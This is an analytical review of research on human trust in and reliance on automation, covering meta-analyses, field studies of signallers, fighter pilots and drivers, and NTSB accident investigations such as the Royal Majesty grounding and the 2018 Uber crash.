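Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the robot analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They found more factors with a significant influence on trust and concluded that the evidence supports the three broad categories of human, robot and context. Statistical significance doesn't measure how large a factor's influence is, since even a small effect can be significant if enough people took part.

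The agreement between these analyses is also weaker support than it appears. *Evolving Trust in Robots* builds on the 2011 analysis. Hancock was an author of both, and his research group also produced the analysis of automation. Any study included in more than one analysis shifts the results of each in the same direction.

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, from the same group, published a further meta-analysis in 2021, on trust in AI. When Hancock, a co-author, presented the results to a workshop at the U.S. National Academies, he described rigorous research on the subject as "threadbare" and named context and human-AI teamwork as perhaps the most neglected topics (Hancock, 2021, *Trust in AI*). He also warned that their model could be used to increase trust even in malevolent systems. This is possible because these analyses count more trust as a positive effect, whether or not the machine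 deserves it.

McKenna and colleagues approached robots from a different direction. They sorted studies by what made the participant vulnerable, because vulnerability is part of most definitions of trust. These are the average effects after they removed four extreme results:

| Situation | Average effect (*g*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 | 0.13 |
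| Being asked for personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Playing a game for money | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Only the effect for uncertain competence is clearly different from zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on performance, although their direct test found no significant difference between the four situations (*p* = 0.53). The effect for large robots is based on three results and could be as big as the one for uncertain competence.

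The label is also misleading because many experiments in the uncertain-competence group did not vary the robot's competence. They compared a robot with a tablet, changed the robot's voice or gaze, or had it make vulnerable remarks instead of neutral ones. The 0.49 measures how much such changes affected trust when people had to rely on a robot, so it does not show that better performance builds more trust than other improvements.

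Averaging such different changes also makes the sign of an effect partly arbitrary. When a study compares a male voice with no voice, the sign of the result depends on which one the researcher treats as the baseline. A pooled effect for "all factors" therefore has no clear meaning, while a pooled effect for higher reliability does, because everyone can agree on the direction.

### The larger analyses of 2025

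Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis, pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI. Yu estimated specific influences separately and corrected the correlations for random error in the questionnaires. The last column shows the range that should contain the true correlation in 80 per cent of settings:

| Influence on trust in AI | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range across settings |
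|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 1.11 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| AI performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | −0.14 to 0.54 |
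| Experience with the task | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.21 |

Performance is well down this list. Its correlation is less than half that of social influence, which here means believing that people who matter to you think you should use the AI. Other people's opinions could plausibly matter this much. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,185 effect sizes on trust between people and found that, in experiments, a person's reputation and closeness to the other party best predicted how trustworthy they seemed.

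Even so, Yu's ranking cannot be taken at face value. The estimate for attitude towards technology is very rough, because its range across settings extends to 1.11 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Attitudes and social influence are also usually measured with the same questionnaire as trust. Someone who tends to tick high numbers will do so for all three, which makes the correlations larger. Experiments that set a machine's accuracy avoid this problem but usually find a smaller effect.

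Yu's results for performance fit this explanation. The correlation was 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments. The experimental figure corresponds to a *d* of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found for robots.

How competent people *think* the AI is had a correlation of 0.70 with trust, higher than anything in the table. Muir and Moray's operators had likewise based their trust mainly on perceived competence. If actual performance affected trust only by changing perceived competence, the correlations would multiply along the chain:

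0.15 = (correlation of actual with perceived competence) × 0.70

The missing correlation, between people's impressions of a machine's performance and its actual performance, would be weak, at about 0.21. This estimate is rough because similar questions may have inflated the 0.70, and the experiments may have varied performance too little for people to notice. But it suggests how performance could be central to people's judgement of a machine even though its actual record predicts their trust poorly.

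*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) examined 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This agrees with Yu's 0.26 for transparency. Neither finding shows whether explanations help people trust the right answers or make them trust all answers more.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and found that an AI's capability, role, range of expertise and human-like qualities all affect whether people accept it. Acceptance differs from trust, because people may accept a system they distrust.

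### Whether performance matters most

All the analyses that estimated the effect of performance itself found that better performance goes with more trust. It is much harder to establish whether performance matters most, partly because a factor's effect size depends on how widely each study varied it.

Suppose trust, on a ten-point scale, rises by 0.3 points for every ten percentage points of reliability, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Comparing a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time with one that is right 55 per cent gives a *d* of 0.8, while comparing 95 with 85 per cent gives 0.2. If a training course raises trust by 0.6 points, its *d* is 0.4. Training then looks half as important as reliability in the first comparison and twice as important in the second, although people respond to reliability in the same way in both.

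The same problem affects correlations. If a factor varies less among the participants than among the people who will use the machine, the correlation shrinks:

*r* in the narrow group = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the wider group and *u* is the factor's standard deviation in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation in the wider one. Suppose years of experience correlate with trust at 0.40 among all operators, and a study recruits operators whose experience varies half as much. Then *u* is 0.5, and the study will find a correlation of about 0.21.

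Both effects probably make the influence of performance look larger in laboratory research. Experimenters often use machines that fail far more frequently than real ones, which widens the range of performance, and they often recruit students of similar age and experience, which narrows the range of operator background. They also cannot put participants in serious danger, so Yu's pooled correlation of only 0.03 for risk is weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could kill someone.

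The outcome in most of these studies is also a questionnaire score. In the 2011 analysis it was almost always a rating that participants gave once, after using the robot. Patton's pooled figures show that such ratings predict behaviour poorly, so a ranking of influences on stated trust may not hold for reliance. In Yu's analysis, performance correlated with trust at 0.28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and at 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour. Yu's test found no significant effect of measurement type, so the gap may be due to chance.

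A pooled correlation near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. The overall correlation between age and trust in AI was −0.01, but older people reported slightly less trust than younger people in studies that measured attitudes (−0.06) and showed more in studies that measured behaviour (0.13). These figures come from different studies, so they do not show that the same people distrusted AI and relied on it anyway.

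Averaging hides interactions in the same way. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the worse alert delayed busy pilots far more than idle ones. A meta-analysis that recorded only the average delay would miss that difference. An influence such as risk could make some people more cautious and others more dependent on the machine, and still have an average effect close to zero.

A fairer comparison would vary reliability, workload and training in the same experiment, over the ranges that operators encounter, and measure both stated trust and reliance. Researchers could then report how much each outcome changes for each percentage point of reliability or hour of training. Those figures would be easier to apply to a new workplace than *r* or *d*, provided the relationship was roughly linear.

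The size of each influence would still depend on which differences in trust one wants to explain. If an airline replaces an autopilot with a much worse one, performance may account for most of the change in its pilots' trust. But performance explains none of the differences in trust among pilots who all use the same autopilot and see it perform equally well, even if each of them would react strongly to a failure.

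## Observing operators of trains, aircraft and cars at work

Researchers who study people at work usually give up random assignment, but they can follow trained operators who have used a machine for years and have something real to lose. Such studies can help explain why people who use the same system differ in how much they leave to it.

### Signallers and automatic route-setting

A railway signaller controls a stretch of line from a workstation and decides which train goes first over each junction. On parts of the British network, Automated Route Setting (ARS) does most of this by setting routes from the timetable and, when trains run late, calculating which should have priority. ARS does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects to disagree with it can set a route before ARS does, or disable it over one section of track, but signallers rarely switch it off completely.

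Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men who had used ARS for at least five years. There were three observations at each workstation, 24 in all, because three of the men happened to be on duty twice. Each lasted from 4.30 to 6 in the afternoon, and every five seconds the observer noted what the signaller was doing:

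| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time (chatting, reading, making tea) | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0% | 21% |

When signallers intervene, they are mostly making a decision that ARS would otherwise have made, so how much they intervene measures how little they rely on it. This is a finer measure than whether ARS was on, because the signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations.

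The timetable was the same for all three observations at a workstation, so Balfe and colleagues attribute the differences there to the signallers. But the three men who were observed twice did not all behave consistently. One behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, but there was disruption on one of the two days. The third intervened far more on one day than on the other, although he was at the same workstation and it reportedly ran smoothly on both days. Some of the apparent difference between signallers may therefore be day-to-day variation in each signaller's behaviour.

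After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS. On average they neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted it, and three strongly disagreed. They all agreed that it performed well when trains were running normally, but they thought it coped badly with disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. They probably left it on because setting every route by hand is a lot of work, and because they could correct single decisions and leave the others to ARS. Most of them would have worked by hand if operators decided only by comparing their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves.

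Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS, that they could rely on it, and that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was. Trust was also unrelated to monitoring, since signallers who watched the screens more did not differ on any statement from those who watched less.

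Understanding may matter this much because ARS does not show signallers what it will do next. If a late express and a stopping train are approaching the same junction, a signaller who knows how ARS ranks late trains can predict that it will let the express through and leave it to set the route. A signaller who doesn't know this has to set the route manually or risk a delay that is hard to undo.

The evidence that trust and intervention are related is fairly good for such a small study. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, there were 57 comparisons, so about three should have been significant by chance. Balfe and colleagues found nine significant results, seven of them for intervention. But a signaller's answers tend to rise and fall together, so one chance difference can produce several of them.

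The evidence that understanding matters *most* is weaker. The gap between the two groups, converted to *d*, was about 1.6 for "I understand how ARS works" and 1.4 for "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". A sample of thirteen people is far too small to show which of the two matters more.

Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation, where reliability and competence have mattered most. A simpler explanation is that the signallers all used the same system and agreed that it worked well in normal conditions, but differed in their understanding of it. Those differences could explain why some of them intervened more than others, while their shared opinion could not. If ARS began to make frequent mistakes, its reliability might matter as much to signallers as it did to the students in the simulated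 pasteurisation plant.

It is also unclear whether understanding ARS reduces intervention or whether signallers who leave it alone learn more about how it behaves. A railway could test this by teaching half of the signallers at each centre how ARS ranks late trains and counting interventions in both halves. It would also need to record delays to judge whether the interventions improved how the trains ran. Balfe and colleagues did not measure this, so their results cannot show which signallers relied on ARS too much or too little.

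### Fighter pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard turn. When the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects an imminent crash, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it protects only those who accept it.

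The developers of an Air Force collision avoidance system did not want it to interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose, so they asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the result as a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop considering a recovery premature and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. If pilots pull up 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system has 1.5 seconds in which it can act without annoying them.

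Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended mainly on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its performance in tests and its use of a manoeuvre that matched their own training. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point of activation, helped them anticipate what the system would do.

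The rule for sensible reliance can explain why false alarms mattered more than the ability to prevent a crash. An unconscious pilot has no chance of recovering alone (*q* is zero), so even a mediocre system would be worth having at that moment, but false alarms affect all the other flights. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would end in such a crash, and the system prevents 98 per cent of these crashes but needlessly interrupts one flight in 50. Leaving it on is then worthwhile if a crash is at least about 2,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up. That is easily true if the pull-up only spoils a training run, but it may be false if the pilot is flying a few metres from another aircraft.

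Pilots on ordinary duty were warier than the system's safety benefit might suggest. According to Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, a summary of work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, researchers surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
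| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, Auto-GCAS made many errors, and pilots knew little about it. Their trust then depended on whether they learned the technical cause of an error. Policies also varied, and some units flew with the system off or switched it off for formation flights. A pilot in such a unit might have trusted the system but could not rely on it while it was off.

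Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model to Integration of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. The technology acceptance model predicts that people use a system if they find it useful and easy to use, and the results supported this prediction. Richardson's measure of use also came from the survey, so pilots who liked the system may have remembered using it more than they did. Recordings from the aircraft could have shown whether this happened.

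Few pilots could judge from their own flying whether the system saved lives, so most relied on what they heard. Even in the third year, when trust was universal, about two-thirds had never experienced an activation. An early save strengthened trust in the first year, and Lyons describes the video-recorded rescue of a student pilot as the turning point in the second. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) covers what is probably the same video and counts that rescue as the system's fourth confirmed save. By the third year, the video was well known among pilots, and another save, involving a student and an instructor, had persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

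It was reasonable for pilots to learn from these stories. A thousand uneventful flights reveal almost nothing about a system that acts only in an emergency, while a single save shows that it can work. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots, but to estimate its reliability one would also need to know how many crashes it failed to prevent. Pilots who survive can tell their colleagues what happened, so news of successes may spread through a squadron more easily than news of failures.

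Trust may also have risen for reasons other than the stories. Lyons reports that engineers used the findings to improve the system, so part of the rise may have been a correct response to a better machine. Instructors added Auto-GCAS to the pilots' curriculum and had pilots practise with the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, a related function that lets a disoriented pilot trigger a recovery. This gave pilots experience of the manoeuvre without an emergency. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, and if sceptics were the first to stop answering, average trust would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Without a group of pilots who missed the videos or the training, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

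Pilots' trust rose despite nuisance activations. In the second year, pilots were increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third, they understood it, could predict it and knew that a fix was coming. In laboratory studies, people likewise kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. An unexplained activation may therefore damage trust more than several that pilots can predict.

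Very high trust can be poorly calibrated. Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to rescue them, although its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The chevrons that make the system predictable also show pilots how much closer to the ground they can fly. To detect this overreliance, researchers would have to compare how low pilots flew before and after they got the system, because neither a trust survey nor a record of whether it was on would reveal the change.

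### Drivers and partial automation

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation adds lane centring, which steers the car within its lane, but the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure*, volunteers drove five cars that had both functions, and in four of them they trusted adaptive cruise control significantly more than lane centring.

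Trust in a new function can settle quickly. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a 2015 study by Beggiato and others in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control for the first time. They read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially.

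Drivers' behaviour may keep changing for longer. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the first and second halves of a four-week trial of Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, in groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. In the second half, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The patterns differed between the groups, which is unsurprising with so few drivers in each. If this change is typical, a company that surveyed its customers after a week could wrongly conclude that they had finished adapting to the system. Beggiato's drivers used a simpler system on a fixed route, so testing this would require measuring trust and behaviour in the same drivers.

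More driving also does not always teach people where a system fails. In Beggiato's study, drivers gradually forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should count the different situations a driver has met, as well as kilometres or hours. Someone who has driven 20,000 kilometres on one dry motorway may know less about the system than someone who has driven 2,000 through roadworks, rain and sharp bends. Calibration could worsen over months of ownership if drivers forget the manual's warnings and encounter nothing on the road that reminds them.

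Drivers partly choose which situations they experience with the system on, so a driver who switches it off whenever it rains never learns how it performs in rain. This selection also makes it hard to compare driving with and without automation.

Suppose drivers look away from the road 10 per cent of the time on motorways and 4 per cent in town, and automation has no effect on this. They spend 50 hours on each kind of road, with the automation on for 40 of the motorway hours and five of the town hours. Overall, they look away 9.3 per cent of the time with the automation on and 5.1 per cent with it off. This near-doubling comes entirely from the roads on which they use the automation. Weather can distort the comparison in the same way, because drivers who switch the system off in fog are also likely to watch the road more closely then.

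The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior under partial vehicle automation* reports a study in which cameras recorded drivers during six to eight weeks of ordinary driving. The researchers included several control conditions so that they could compare automated and manual driving despite differences in road, weather and traffic. The drivers also completed the same experimental sessions before and after those weeks.

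The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reported that partial automation was associated with a higher workload in the experimental sessions, as measured by a task in which drivers had to detect a signal. Supervising a machine properly may be hard work, and some drivers may respond by no longer supervising it. This could explain the evidence that drivers become distracted, even though a higher workload should leave them less attention to spare for a phone. One could test this by checking whether the drivers whose workload rises most at first are also the ones who later look away most.

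Researchers also need to check the conditions around each takeover. A driver who takes the wheel before a roundabout may be avoiding a known limit of the system, while one who grabs it as the car drifts out of its lane is correcting an error. A log records both simply as takeovers. A driver who learns the system's limits might take over more often but almost always early, so a rising count could mean better-calibrated trust rather than less trust. Researchers can use video of the road ahead to tell the two cases apart, but they still have to judge what the driver expected.

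Glances are just as ambiguous, because the danger of looking away depends on the road and the traffic. Looking at a display for two seconds is less dangerous on an empty, straight road than beside a lorry that is about to change lanes, so a useful record has to show both each glance and the traffic at that moment.

### When the operator does not choose

At work, someone other than the operator may decide whether a system is on. If a squadron orders its pilots to keep the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) on, a log will show 100 per cent use whether they trust the system or resent it. Distrust would have to show up elsewhere, for example in pilots pulling up early so that the system never takes over. On the railway, Balfe and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the individual decisions that signallers took over from automatic route setting (ARS), which were still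 at each signaller's discretion.

Compulsory use can also create trust. Pilots had to practise with the Pilot-Activated Recovery System in training, and Lyons reports that this familiarity increased their trust in Auto-GCAS. If a study found that pilots in units with compulsory training trusted the system more, the rule might have produced the trust, or commanders who already trusted the system might have made the rule.

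An organisation can sometimes assign a new system at random in the workplace. An air force that plans to install a new display at ten bases could draw lots for the five that get it first, then compare pilots at the two sets of bases until the other five get it too. The stakes, the training and the pilots would all be real. But with only ten bases, a single popular commander or narrowly averted accident could still affect the result, because pilots at the same base hear the same stories.

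People may also behave differently because someone is watching. A researcher sat beside the signallers, and any conversation with her counted as quiet time. Cameras in cars are less intrusive, and drivers may forget about them after a few days.

Even long periods of observation seldom capture a serious failure. The railway study covered 36 hours of work, in which only a few sessions had any real disruption and none had an emergency, so it shows how signallers rely on ARS in fairly ordinary conditions. Most of what we know about how operators behave when a trusted system fails badly comes from investigations after accidents, including those involving automated cars.

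## Accident and field reports

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, and does not assign fault or blame. Its reports combine recordings, equipment tests and interviews. Investigators can often use this evidence to establish what a system did and what its operators could have noticed, but what the operators thought is harder to establish.

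### The *Royal Majesty*, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which began to separate from its connector within an hour of departure.

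Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. So the autopilot steered by the estimate for about 33 hours (Lee and See give 24), while wind and sea pushed the ship off its route at an average of half a knot.

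An alarm was supposed to catch such errors by sounding if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were essentially identical, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

The GPS receiver gave only a one-second series of chirps and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. At the console, a radar map showed the ship on its planned track. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS, so the plots repeated the error. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground.

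In the last hours, there were also signs outside the ship that it was off course. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at the time and place he expected and assumed it marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action.

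The navigation system had been in use for three years, and the officers were used to short episodes of unreliable GPS data, which usually set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump. They therefore had good reason to expect that a GPS failure would be obvious. The NTSB believes that they came to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver's screen. Their trust was appropriate for the failures they had experienced but not for a silent one.

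Their training did little to correct this. None of the officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge, which brings the navigation systems together at one console. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no classroom or simulator course and no exam. The cruise line had not bought the training that the manufacturer offered.

The NTSB's probable cause covers three of the four influences: the officers' overreliance on automation and inadequate training (operator background), the design of the bridge system (the system), and the company's failure to train the officers and its poor operating procedures (the environment). It also includes the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB ruled out weather and fatigue as factors, although good weather may have made the officers less careful. They were using only one of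 their radars, as they usually did in clear conditions, and the second officer had set it to a range too short to show Nantucket.

The NTSB report criticises the officers' watchkeeping at length, so *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, goes too far in objecting that the NTSB concentrated on automation and virtually ignored basic seamanship. But the objection points to a real ambiguity. An officer who ignores his lookouts may trust the GPS too much, or he may be a poor watchkeeper who would also have ignored them on an older ship.

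### The Uber test car, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

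| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
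| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

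Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The operator was therefore the main safeguard, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

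She had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system in control, and Uber's test cars had done so about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. These figures don't show how often operators had to correct the system.

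The operator's training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a timely alert, but the alert before the collision came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

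The NTSB names the operator's distraction by her phone as the main cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Most of these are environmental factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

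### Two weapons in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The inquiry therefore points to the system, the circumstances and the crew's training. The crew seem to have relied on their system much as the army had trained them to, unlike Uber's operator, who broke her employer's rule against using a phone.

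The U.S. Army sent the armed ground robot SWORDS to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers reportedly never used it in the field. Hancock and colleagues write in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot was fully operational, but that soldiers did not trust it to work safely because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements. They take this account from a 2010 paper by Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, and it should be treated as unconfirmed. It does not establish whether soldiers refused to use the robot or their commanders kept it out of action.

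If the account is accurate, the refusal was not necessarily underreliance. An armed robot that moves unexpectedly could kill the soldiers beside it, so even a small chance of a malfunction may outweigh its benefits. Hancock and colleagues contrast SWORDS with a bomb-disposal robot that its unit named Sgt. Talon and "promoted" for its good work. The two robots differed in their records, but also in the harm a failure could cause, since a bomb-disposal robot that fails may leave a bomb intact, while an armed robot may fire at the wrong person.

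### How investigators infer trust

Investigators compare sources because each one leaves something out. The Uber operator said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the automated system. The tablet's log showed no such activity. Video showed where she was looking, but not her phone. The streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the trip.

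On the *Royal Majesty*, a device that logged course and speed helped to establish when the GPS lost its signals. After that point, the logged course alternated between 197 and 0 degrees and the logged speed stayed at 12.7 knots, although the ship was steering about 336 degrees. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. Yet at about 19:20 the ship passed a buoy some 15 miles from the one he expected, and there was no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the GPS against Loran-C.

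These records show reliance more clearly than trust. The second officer's explanation that he had checked the GPS is fairly direct evidence that he believed it. The NTSB wrote more cautiously that the officers as a group "may have believed" the GPS was reliable enough to make a second source unnecessary. The Uber operator clearly left the car unchecked, but she may have done so because she thought it drove well, because she was bored, or because she wanted to see the programme. Testimony cannot always establish why someone relied on a system, since people may misremember what they believed or have reasons to protect themselves.

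### Only failures are investigated

Accident reports seldom show how often the behaviour they describe does no harm. Suppose ships make 100,000 voyages, and the GPS fails silently on one in 1,000. Crews cross-check their position on 20 per cent of voyages, which always reveals a failure, and every undetected failure ends in a grounding. There will be 80 groundings, and investigators will find that none of the crews had cross-checked. Crews will also have skipped the check on 79,920 voyages that ended safely.

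The groundings would show that cross-checking could have prevented the accidents, but not that the 80 crews were unusually careless or trusted the GPS more than other crews did. Studying only the groundings would also leave out the 20 crews who caught the failure, whose behaviour would be just as informative.

About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road, and nothing happened. Her longest glance in the three minutes before the collision was 6.9 seconds. The outcome was therefore a poor measure of how closely she was supervising the car.

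Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators who had broken the phone rule. The real number could have been much higher, because Uber checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. It could have estimated the number by reviewing a random sample of trips, much as researchers use cameras to study ordinary drivers.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

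The NTSB calls the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It describes complacency as a decline in performance resulting from inadequate monitoring of an automated system. If complacency means only this, it cannot explain why she monitored the car inadequately, because inadequate monitoring is already part of the definition.

The NTSB also quotes a definition from a NASA report, in which complacency involves self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. Complacency in this sense could cause poor monitoring, but showing that it did requires evidence of what the operator assumed. The NTSB relies mainly on earlier research, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. This research makes complacency plausible in the operator's case but does not rule out boredom or a habit of using the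 phone while driving.

Comparing the operator's behaviour across trips would be a better test. If she looked at her phone just as often when driving manually on similar roads, the automation was probably not the reason. If she looked at her phone more as she gained experience with the system, and less after the system made an error, complacency would be a better explanation.

A related objection is that investigators may call operators complacent without specifying how often they should have checked. As Moray argued about optimal monitoring, even someone who checks sensibly will miss some failures. In Tempe, however, the operator's monitoring can be judged by a standard that does not depend on the outcome. A driver who looks away for several seconds at 45 miles per hour cannot respond to a hazard that requires action within two to four seconds. Seven of the operator's glances away in the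 last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. Her monitoring was inadequate by this standard, even if complacency was not the cause.

The standard is less clear for the *Royal Majesty*. The cruise line required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify how or require them to compare the GPS with Loran-C, so an officer could have followed the rule and still missed the error.

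### What accidents reveal that experiments cannot

An experimenter could not let a ship with 1,509 people on board drift towards a shoal for 33 hours. An ordinary laboratory study also could not reproduce three years of experience in which GPS failures were almost always obvious. The students in the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, knew that the alarm would miss some events.

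Some findings in these reports do not depend on knowing what the operators thought. After the grounding, tests confirmed that the GPS receiver sent dead-reckoning positions to the autopilot when its antenna was disconnected. Other ships might have had the same fault, and the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within two months.

Investigations can also lead organisations to collect the missing data. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Records from such cameras include all the trips on which nothing went wrong, so researchers could use them to measure how often operators look away and whether they do so more as they gain experience.

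## AI coding agents: usage records, a survey and an experiment

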